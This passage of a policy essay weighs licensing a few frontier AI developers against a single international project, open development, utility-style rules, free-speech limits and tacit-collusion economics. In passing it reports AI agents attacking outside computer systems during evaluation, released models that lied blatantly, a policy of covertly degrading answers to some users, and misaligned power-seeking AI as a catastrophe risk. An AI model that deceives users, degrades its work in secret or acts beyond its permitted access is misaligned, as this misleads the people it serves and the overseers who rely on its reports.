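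Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more generous about Amodei's motives but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his proposal. The companies' stake in a rule is a good reason to examine its details, but a rule that benefits them may still be worth having.

### What each side gives up

Under licensing, people who want a single project would get a check on training and a group of developers small enough to inspect. They would give up the monopoly, which would let the leader pause for months without being overtaken. They would mind this less if a regulator could make all the companies slow down together.

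Supporters of open development would still be free to build models below the threshold and would have a choice of suppliers above it. They would lose the right to work at the frontier without permission, and they would probably also find it harder to release open-weight models. A regulator with the power to reverse releases could make a company switch off a model on its own servers, but it couldn't recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded, so it would have reason to be stricter about open-weight models from the start.

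The companies would keep their property and most of their profits but give up some secrecy and the final say over when to release a model. Ball thinks many would accept this to get predictable rules, as much of the cryptocurrency industry did after facing unpredictable enforcement. The government would gain a veto and could see inside the laboratories without paying for the training, but it would have to leave day-to-day decisions to people it does not employ.

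### What has to be true

The case depends on six premises, each of which evidence could support or undermine.

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first at licensed companies, and outsiders take long enough to catch up for defenders to prepare. One test is to compare the lag in a field such as cybersecurity, recently six to seven months for open-weight models, with the time it takes to fix the weaknesses that a new model finds.
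2. The frontier has few developers without a legal cap, but more than one. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four possible markets, according to whether entry is expensive and whether models become interchangeable. In two of them entry is cheap, and a regulator might have far more than five companies to watch. The cost of matching last year's best model would give early warning.
3. The regulator can do the work. It could publish the share of frontier models it finishes evaluating on time, and it could plant known flaws in test models to see how many its evaluators find.
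4. The companies go on competing after they start meeting to agree on standards. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, expects them to, because technology executives are so combative and Mark Zuckerberg in particular wants no part of a group like the oil exporters' cartel. Better evidence would be falling prices for a given level of capability, and companies that still publicise each other's faults.
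5. When one developer fails, the others can take its place. This would be doubtful if the same defect turned up in several companies' models, or if customers who lost one model could not get a comparable one within weeks.
6. The regulator will turn down a powerful company and admit a qualified newcomer. If it has done neither after several years of applications from both, the licence is probably protecting the companies that already hold it.

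## The case for a single project instead

Some people think even four or five licensed companies would be too many. A regulator could hold them all to the same standard, but each would still train its own systems, and any of them could make an irreversible mistake. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that having many developers may make it harder to coordinate on safety.

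### More developers, more chances of disaster

A commenter on LessWrong argued for a single project in reply to Hadshar and Davidson's paper for Forethought, comparing building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned AIs, which pursue the goals people intended, and others are misaligned. More developers draw more balls, which raises the chance that one is misaligned. The image comes from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that if people keep inventing things, they may eventually invent something that wrecks civilisation by default.

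The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If aligned AIs could reliably stop a misaligned one, extra developers would add much less risk. The commenter doubts that aligned AIs could do this, because people are easy to kill and extort, and because engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons seem to favour the attacker. An aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would then provide little protection.

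If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all *n* developers avoid one is 0.95^*n*, so the risk of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^*n*. The table below is only an illustration, since 5 percent was the commenter's example and nobody knows the real figure.

| Developers | Risks fully independent | Half of each risk has a cause common to all | Shared safety findings halve each risk |
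|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| 6 | 26% | 16% | 14% |

The risks are probably not fully independent. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in the standard method could affect all of them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an extreme case in which disaster strikes when the most advanced technology crosses an unknown threshold. A second firm just behind the leader then adds no risk of its own, though it may push the leader to go further. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, two rivals go at least as far as a monopolist would, but in several versions of the model they do not go much further. A single project would then be only slightly safer than two companies that can watch each other.

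However, each developer's risk may rise with the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger share on speed, so six developers might each run a risk well above 5 percent. This supports having fewer developers, but not necessarily only one. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them so that they can afford both safety and progress, which would be a licensed oligopoly with subsidies. In the model, a cautious public project could also make private competitors more careful, but only if they stay in business.

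A single project is safer only if it is about as careful as the companies it replaces. If four companies each trained one generation of models, with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 19 percent. A single project with a 20 percent chance would be more dangerous, and one that trained four generations, each with an independent 5 percent risk, would be just as dangerous as the four companies. The commenter therefore wants a project that inspects every system closely and builds the next only when it is confident that system will be aligned.

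Davidson replied that one good developer might make the others safer, for instance by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it. In the table's last column, two developers whose findings halve each other's risk are together as safe as one working alone. For four to be that safe, shared findings would have to cut each developer's risk by about three-quarters, to 1.3 percent. Davidson would also rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

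The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable methods to their competitors. If a company did share a solution to alignment, the commenter saw a 75 percent chance that this would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe. The commenter put the chance at only 30 percent if the company instead shared convincing evidence that standard training produces power-seeking AI. The commenter later pointed out that several companies had released models that lied blatantly and that customers had used them anyway. Davidson agreed that this was discouraging, but he didn't expect a typical government project to do much better.

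### A partnership of allies

A detailed plan for a joint project comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies would form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training. Belfield's model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which the United States leads, allies share the cost and a private company is the main contractor. The partnership would grow in five phases:

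1. The governments agree on a pilot project and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster, trains a frontier model and gives its members access.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partnership repeats the process on a larger scale, with a new decision to invest every one or two years.
4. The remaining private and national projects join.
5. The partnership accepts monitoring, of the kind used in arms control, to reassure rivals such as China, which could not join.

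In the fourth phase, chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. Other buyers would get those chips after the partnership had moved on to the next generation. A company could join the partnership, build smaller models or develop products from the partnership's models. The governments would not ban private frontier training, but if the sales were exclusive, the effect on a company that wanted to stay independent would be much the same, and the company would have no regulator's refusal to challenge in court.

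Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult its allies and the companies. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The other members could influence decisions by threatening to withdraw the money, chips and expertise the project depends on, but this threat would weaken once the United States had a trained model and a working cluster.

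Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he does not claim to settle the question. He concedes that an allied project would be more bureaucratic than a market and could discourage a variety of approaches, and he notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

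One of his main arguments has become less pressing. In 2024 he expected the cost of a frontier training run to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, which would give governments and companies a reason to share it. The cost may still get that high, but so far private investors have kept paying, and no developer has had to join a public project for lack of money. The United States also has no institution that could run such a project. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the SI Force has no statutory authority.

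### An international project with a US majority

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, would give allies more formal power. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development, but thinks that is worth it for a lead long enough to let the project stop and start when necessary.

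The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the rules, and new members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

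The requirement that other founders agree would probably be the more important check. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought all 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of at most 77 voting shares, slightly more than two-thirds. It would then need only five of the other eight founders to agree.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt each model and give every founder a part, so that nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He admits that the United States might reject the kill switches. A milder version would let each country destroy only its own chips. The reason for such precautions,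 according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), is that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI improves fast enough. For the same reason, the paper recommends that any governing arrangement be temporary.

The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also includes a licence. A member country could train a model with more than 10^27 operations only with the organisation's approval, and inspectors would check that the model was not being given the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. Countries outside the project would also have to ask permission, or lose all trade in AI. The project would therefore have a monopoly on the most dangerous kind of training, but other developers could still get permission to build large models.

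Besides the plan's bureaucracy and concentration of power, MacAskill worries that nobody has governed a technology this way before. Since first writing the proposal, he has become less sure that the world needs such a project. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a fairly muted effect, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly, because there would be less need for a pause that only a monopolist could carry out.

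### One project to train, several companies to sell

Another commenter on the Forethought paper proposed a hybrid in which a single project does all the pre-training and tests the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the models to particular uses, build products and compete for customers. Monitors would make sure that the project did only pre-training and testing, and did not sell services to the public, lobby politicians or try to shape public opinion.

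This would preserve some of the benefits of competition, because customers could choose between products and a company that charged too much for its own work would lose business. But every company would depend on the project as its only supplier, so someone would have to regulate the price and quality of what it supplied. A hidden flaw in the original model could also end up in every product, so customers could not escape it by switching companies.

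The hybrid would also let companies that received the same pre-trained model race to make it more capable. OpenAI's o1 showed that a model can gain much of its ability after pre-training. Companies might take less care in order to get ahead, and to prevent this, someone would have to inspect their later training as well.

Belfield's partnership could work similarly, passing its models to licensed organisations in each member country. He compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies uranium to nuclear power stations. Inspectors would monitor the recipients to stop them from copying a model or training it to do something dangerous. In practice, the hybrid would probably be a licensed oligopoly that buys from a monopoly. The largest training runs would be easier to limit, but the government would still have to oversee several companies, and the project as well.

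The project might also be hard to confine to pre-training. To find out how dangerous a model could become, the project would have to do some later training itself, including training models to do AI research. Its staff would then have highly capable research agents before any of the companies did. The commenter who proposed the hybrid said more work was needed to see whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

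### What a single project could lose

Supporters of licensing several developers expect a single project to be run worse than the best private company. Its results would depend on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which ideas to pursue and how to fix a failing training run. With competition, the company that makes these decisions best can pull ahead, but a badly managed monopoly has no rival to replace it. One commenter on the Forethought paper suggested that a poorly run organisation could make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget.

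Some people who fear AI would welcome the delay. Another commenter thought the most important effect of centralisation would be to slow progress a lot. One of the paper's authors called that position reasonable but did not favour bureaucracy that slows everything and makes people less competent, because work on reducing the risks also has to be done well.

Nuclear fusion was the commenters' main example of lost innovation. Researchers pursued many designs in the 1960s, but supporters of large tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped magnetic reactors, then won most of the public funding for about half a century. One commenter thought this had prevented people from finding better designs. Another replied that fusion first needed better magnets, electronics and materials. A third roughly estimated that half of today's fusion companies use 1960s designs other than the tokamak. This suggests that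 researchers gave up on some ideas too early, but it doesn't show that those ideas would have produced power any sooner.

The most serious objection to a single project is that nobody else could contain its failure. In the comments on the Forethought paper, Hadshar answered the urn argument by saying she worried more about the harm from one misaligned AI with no equals than from misaligned AIs in a world that also has powerful aligned ones. In the illustration with four independent companies, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one fails. If the other companies could contain about three-quarters of those failures, the overall risk would fall to 5 percent, the same as for a single project. Anyone who thinks attack is much easier than defence will expect the companies to contain far fewer failures, and will have good reason to prefer one developer.

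## The case against licensing anyone

Supporters of a single project and supporters of several licensed developers agree that the state should decide who may train the most capable models. Their critics include advocates of open development, who think licensing would give the licensed companies too much power. Others think governments could never enforce it. A group of antimonopoly lawyers wants governments to control AI companies at least as tightly as a licence would, but with the rules long applied to railways and telephone companies.

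### Power for the companies that keep the models

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe against every misuse, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator that demands a guarantee of safety can get one only if developers keep the model itself private and offer the public a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But the people who hold the model can do far more with it than customers can. They can retrain it for new tasks, study how it works and use it to build its successor, so their advantage grows with each generation.

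Howard could accept this if AI progress stalled, though licensing would then be unnecessary and might give a few companies a protected market. He thinks the gap would be unsustainable if AI became the most powerful technology in history, because everyone who wanted money or power would try to train a full model, steal one, or take over a company or licensing board that controlled one. His objection is therefore strongest in the situation for which Anderljung and colleagues designed their proposals.

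Howard would regulate how people use AI instead. The law would punish people who use a model to do harm, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass an audit first. Governments would also secure the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA. Open models would let experts everywhere look for threats and build defences.

Supporters of licensing reply that harm can start before release. Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Yet the OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems were apparently still under evaluation. If evaluation counts as use, a law on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, where it would look much like regulation of development. Supporters can also argue that nobody can take back an open model. Lawfare makes that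 point too, though it calls the drug-style approval suggested by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, an overreaction.

Some of Howard's claims from July 2023 have held up poorly. He wrote that "we have time" and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. That date is still far off, but dangerous capabilities came sooner than he suggested. Less than three years after he wrote, in April 2026, Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to the Center for American Progress. He also thought any large company could afford to build a frontier model, because GPT-4 had cost perhaps $100 million and even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies had $7 billion in annual revenue. The full cost of a new frontier model is now billions of dollars, according to Konwinski, in *Concentration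 of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). A $2 billion model would take more than a quarter of that smallest company's annual revenue, compared with 1.4 percent for GPT-4. Howard was right that open models would improve quickly. They were worse than GPT-4 when he wrote, and the best of them are now about three months behind the leading public models.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. He objects to what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the best models only by joining one of a few secretive companies. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could, without telling users, give worse answers to those who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski is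 bothered that the company thought the decision was its to make. He wants a research commons, funded with public and philanthropic money, that would give scientists from many institutions enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits that its budget could not match those of the largest laboratories.

Konwinski's plan is easier to combine with licensing than Howard's is. A public regulator would take some decisions away from the companies, and the commons could apply for a licence. The two sides would probably disagree about publication. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" but gives no rule for when the commons should keep a dangerous model private.

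### A licence that nobody can enforce

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that malicious developers would train models without a licence. To catch them, governments would have to watch data centres for large training runs, and then for smaller and smaller ones as costs fell. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image-recognition system to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $23 million seven years later.

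They estimated that someone could train Falcon, then one of the best open models, for less than $1 million. Falcon used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices they cite, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore assumes prices near the bottom of that range or a bulk discount, but thousands of organisations could afford even the higher figure. Their argument has held up for capabilities that are a few years old, but not for the frontier, where costs have kept rising.

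They also worry about everyone depending on a few models. An attacker who finds a weakness in one model can exploit every product built on it. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares this to the way computer worms exploited Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If every employer screened applications with the same model, one bad judgement could lead all of them to reject an applicant. And if a government relied on licences for protection and someone stole a model's weights, the government could have few other defences. These concerns are stronger arguments against a single project than against five competing developers. Thousands of products already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023 without any licensing law, so licensing would probably prolong such dependence more than create it.

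In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing could delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few years at most. After Mythos, they cut that estimate to a few months in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), because open-weight models follow so closely behind closed ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and even API access, and it would face the same demand for restrictions with each new capability. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

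In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin also argues that governments will find it politically difficult to keep up any policy of restraint because AI has so many beneficial uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks from any source. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get AI-assisted security testing, people who reported software flaws would get rewards, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders more carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free for anyone to use and became a core part of cyber defence. But they concede that early internet attacks did serious damage before defences caught up, that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence again, and that limits on access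 might help for a short time. They also acknowledge the US government's poor record on resilience.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to stop the spread of AI is a mistake. But she criticises open-source advocates who end the argument there, because the danger remains. She wants governments to build defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

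Supporters of licensing can accept much of this. Even three months would be useful if software makers got early access to a new model and fixed the flaws it found, and a licence could require the developer to give them that access. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments would come to rely on the licence and neglect the defences. The more fundamental disagreement is about what kind of technology AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread through society gradually, like electricity, but they grant that limiting the number of developers would be an appealing approach, "possibly even a necessary one", if AI became a superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could accept all their evidence about costs and still want a licence, as long as it covered the few companies likely to get there first.

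### Standards for everyone

Wheeler's objection in Brookings is also partly practical. When he ran the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), it shut down a pirate radio station made up of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. He similarly expects "pirate AI" built on open models. His comparison understates how hard a licence would be to enforce, because pirate stations rarely reach beyond a neighbourhood and the FCC can trace their signals, while someone who runs a downloaded model at home sends out no signal to trace.

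Wheeler would set standards for the effects of AI and apply them to every provider, large or small. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The toy had to meet the FCC's limits on interference, but the manufacturer decided how to design it. Government, industry and civil society would write the AI standards together, and the new agency he proposes would enforce them. He would also require developers of the most powerful models to have teams of testers look for dangers. He notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI required such tests without any licence. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

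Supporters of licensing would ask what happens to a model that fails. If the agency can only fine the developer, the penalty may come after an irreversible release. If it can keep the model off the market, Wheeler's system comes close to approving each model, as the MONITOR Act would. The main difference would then be that his rules also cover small developers and give nobody a protected position. Covering small developers would give up the advantage of having only a few companies to watch.

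### Treating AI companies as utilities

The antimonopoly critics do not object to strong regulation in general. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They found that Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to produce the smallest chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing. Licensing model developers would leave the chip and cloud layers as they are.

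They doubt that ordinary antitrust law can fix this, because courts act case by case and often years after the damage. They would rather set rules in advance, most of them borrowed from older industries.

| Tool | Earlier use | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | A 1906 law barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake | Cloud companies could not also sell models or applications |
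| Equal access | Utilities had to publish their prices and charge customers alike | Cloud and model companies would serve all customers on the same terms |
| Interoperability | Customers could keep their phone number when they changed company | Customers could switch models without rewriting their software |
| Public option | Cities collected rubbish in competition with private firms | The government would run its own computing cloud |
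| Cooperative | Early turnpikes and canals often gave voting control to their customers | Universities and non-profits would own a research cloud |

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to equal access where both would work, because it is easier to see that a company owns a forbidden business than to prove that it quietly favours its own products. They also disagree with Howard about open models, which still depend on the dominant companies for chips and cloud services. A large company can also profit from other people's open software, as Amazon did when it built a paid database service on the open-source program MongoDB.

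They warned in 2024 that open models might quickly fall behind those of companies that own every layer. That has not happened so far, if one measures the gap in months. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources. The model layer was evidently easier to enter than it had looked, although DeepSeek still needed Nvidia's chips.

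Narechania and Sitaraman offer much less on dangerous capabilities, and they make clear that they are not trying to solve every problem with AI. They suggest that the government could hold cloud or model companies liable for what their customers do, or license only customers with suitable training. They recognise that such checks could also make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

Some of their tools could make dangerous models harder to control. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Anthropic initially restricted Mythos to a handful of partners because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. A strict equal-access rule without a safety exception would have forbidden this. Supporters of licensing can reply that utility rules govern who can use a model and at what price, but not whether anyone should release it. Licensing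 and utility rules can also work together. Many utilities already need a licence to operate, and the cheap access that Hadshar and Davidson would require of a leading developer is effectively a utility duty.

### Whether refusing a licence restrains speech

Licensing faces a further obstacle in the United States, where the First Amendment bars the government from restricting free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it occurs. If releasing a model is a form of speech, requiring a licence to release it would be a prior restraint.

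Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train a model are probably protected, since people write, read and discuss them, but that the weights probably are not. They rely on a case from the 1990s in which Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program. The courts treated the program's readable source code as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code. The case did not create a binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. They think a model's output is probably protected as the speech of the person using it.

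Even if a court found that a licence restricted speech, they think the licence could survive. From cases about film censors and parade permits, they draw four conditions:

- The standards for approval must be clear.
- The decision must come promptly.
- An applicant must be able to go to court.
- The government must justify a refusal.

A test for certain content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, would probably also face strict scrutiny. The government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, which it rarely manages. Mark and Scher are encouraged by a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. They expect judges to be persuaded more easily by the risk of biological weapons than by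 the risk of losing control over AI, which may seem too abstract. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has reason to hope that courts would uphold such laws. But *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, also calls it highly unlikely that the Supreme Court would rule out all control of models.

EFF, which fought the encryption controls, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules if they are rational and evenhanded. EFF was writing after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models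 off for everyone. Ten days before the Commerce order, Trump's order on voluntary review had disclaimed any mandatory licence.

According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He considers the legal basis plausible for restricting the weights but doubtful for restricting customers' use of a model over the internet, because the weights never leave the company's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also casts doubt on whether such access counts as an export. The order would do badly on the first of Mark and Scher's four conditions, since the department published no standard and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

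Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Supporters of licensing see this as a reason to pass a law, so that courts have a published standard to hold the government to. In a proposal published days before the order arrived, Amodei had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

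## How many firms it takes to keep them competing

Firms can restrain competition without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. Economists call this tacit collusion. For example, two petrol stations at the same junction may both charge high prices for years, because each can see the other's sign and knows its rival would match a price cut within hours. Competition law mostly punishes agreements, so tacit collusion is often legal even when customers pay as much as a cartel would charge them.

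A regulator that licensed only a few AI developers would have to consider how many it takes to keep them competing. That depends on how much a firm would gain by competing while the others held back, and how much it would lose afterwards.

### When holding back pays

Suppose that *n* firms make the same product at the same cost, that each could serve the whole market, and that they set prices once per period. If they all charge the monopoly price, they split the industry's profit of π per period equally, and each gets π/*n*. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost π that period. From the next period on, the others punish it by selling at cost, so no firm makes a profit again.

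The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and patient firms have a high one. A firm that keeps to the monopoly price can expect

π/*n* + δπ/*n* + δ²π/*n* + … = π/(*n*(1 − δ)).

A defector gets π once and then nothing. Holding back is at least as profitable if 1/(*n*(1 − δ)) is 1 or more, which means that

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The size of the market cancels out, but adding firms makes restraint harder to sustain, because each firm has a smaller share of the profit to protect and more customers to win from rivals. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, also expresses the limit as an interest rate. Restraint can last if the rate per period is no higher than 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of firms.

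Some firms choose how much to produce and then take whatever price clears the market. An AI company that has ordered its chips a year ahead is in a somewhat similar position. Suppose that the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Each of *n* colluding firms then earns 1/(4*n*) per period, a defector earns (*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²) once, and each firm earns 1/(*n* + 1)² per period after collusion breaks down and ordinary competition returns. Comparing the two streams of profit gives

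δ ≥ (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

| Firms | Lowest discount factor if firms set prices | The same limit as an interest rate | Lowest discount factor if firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% | 0.67 |

The threshold rises more slowly when firms set quantities instead of prices, because a defector that produces more also lowers the price it gets. With six firms, a price-cutter multiplies its profit by six for one period, while a firm that raises its output only doubles it. The punishment for defecting also gets harsher as the number of quantity-setting firms grows. When two such firms go back to competing, they lose 11 percent of their profit, but six lose about half.

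Going from three price-setting firms to two lowers the threshold for sustaining collusion by 25 percent, whereas going from five to four lowers it by 6 percent. Ivaldi and colleagues use these figures to judge mergers, but they apply equally when a regulator revokes a licence. Removing one of three developers would help the rest collude far more than removing one of five would.

Large companies rarely face an interest rate of 20 percent a year, let alone 20 percent a month, so by this formula even six firms should be able to collude easily. But the formula gives only the conditions under which collusion could last. Competing in every period is also a stable outcome. Firms may be unable to agree on a price or to see what their rivals are doing, or they may doubt that the market will last long in its present form. Doubt about the market's future lowers the effective discount factor. If a firm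 discounts next year's profit by 5 percent and sees a 30 percent chance that a rival's breakthrough will end the contest first, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.665, which is just too low for three firms to sustain collusion.

### How a licence would change the conditions

Ivaldi and colleagues calculate how other features of a market change the threshold, mostly for two price-setting firms. Without those features, two such firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain collusion. The examples in the table use the paper's formulas, and the last column gives the likely effect of a licence.

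| Condition | Lowest discount factor | Example | A licence would probably make collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each period, a newcomer drives prices down to cost with probability *m* | 1/(2 − *m*) | 0.67 if *m* = 0.5 | Easier |
| Demand vanishes with probability *s*, and firms cannot tell this from cheating | 1/(2(1 − *s*)) | 0.63 if *s* = 0.2 | Easier, if rivals see the reports |
| An innovator wipes out the existing firms with probability *r* | 1/(2(1 − *r*)) | 0.71 if *r* = 0.3 | Easier, if it slows innovation |
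| One firm has a cost advantage *g* | 1/(2 − *g*) | 0.67 if *g* = 0.5 | Probably easier |
| Firms can change their prices only every *T* periods | (1/2)^(1/*T*) | 0.84 if *T* = 4 | Little different |
| Demand grows at a rate *h* and nobody enters | 1/(2(1 + *h*)) | 0.42 if *h* = 0.2 | Easier, if it keeps newcomers out |

The most predictable effect of licensing is to make entry harder. High prices attract newcomers, and firms that expect to lose their profits to a newcomer have less reason to protect them by competing less hard. In the table's example, an even chance of entry in each period does as much to prevent collusion as a third permanent competitor. A costly licensing process would lower that chance, and a fixed number of licences, like those for mobile-phone networks, could remove it. A growing market usually draws in newcomers, but if the law keeps them out, growth makes collusion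 easier to sustain because the existing firms have larger future profits to protect.

Visibility matters because firms cannot punish cheating that they don't notice. In the second row, a firm that suddenly sells nothing does not know whether demand has collapsed or a rival has cut its price. To deter cheating, it must start a price war either way, and the price wars that follow a collapse in demand make collusion less profitable. If such collapses are more likely than not, collusion cannot last. Licensing would require registration, audits and incident reports, all of which could show rivals more of what each company does. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that figures for individual firms help colluders more than industry totals do, and that detailed data are much less useful to colluders if published late. A regulator could therefore collect detailed information but publish only industry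 totals, a year later.

Innovation is the main reason to doubt that AI developers could collude today. Ivaldi and colleagues list it, along with easy entry and infrequent interaction, among the few conditions that can decide whether collusion is possible, and they see little scope for collusion where innovation drives the market. But a licence that limited the pace of development would weaken this protection. If the limits cut the yearly chance of a decisive innovation from 40 to 20 percent, the minimum discount factor at which two firms could sustain collusion would fall from 0.83 to 0.63.

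Unequal costs hinder collusion because the firm with lower costs would lose less in a price war. Suppose customers will pay at most $10, and the two firms' costs are $4 and $5.50 per sale. The lower-cost firm could undercut its rival and still make almost $1.50 on each sale. If the two split the market equally, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.67. Letting the lower-cost firm sell more can reduce this to 0.57. Licensing would probably make companies more alike, because common standards would impose similar work on all of them and fixed compliance costs would drive out the weakest.

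Differences in computing capacity also make collusion harder to sustain. A company short of chips gains little by undercutting its rivals, since it cannot serve their customers, but it also cannot do much to punish a rival that undercuts it. A company with far more computing power than the others therefore has the most to gain from undercutting them and the least to fear from their retaliation. Licensing would not change this unless the regulator also controlled access to chips.

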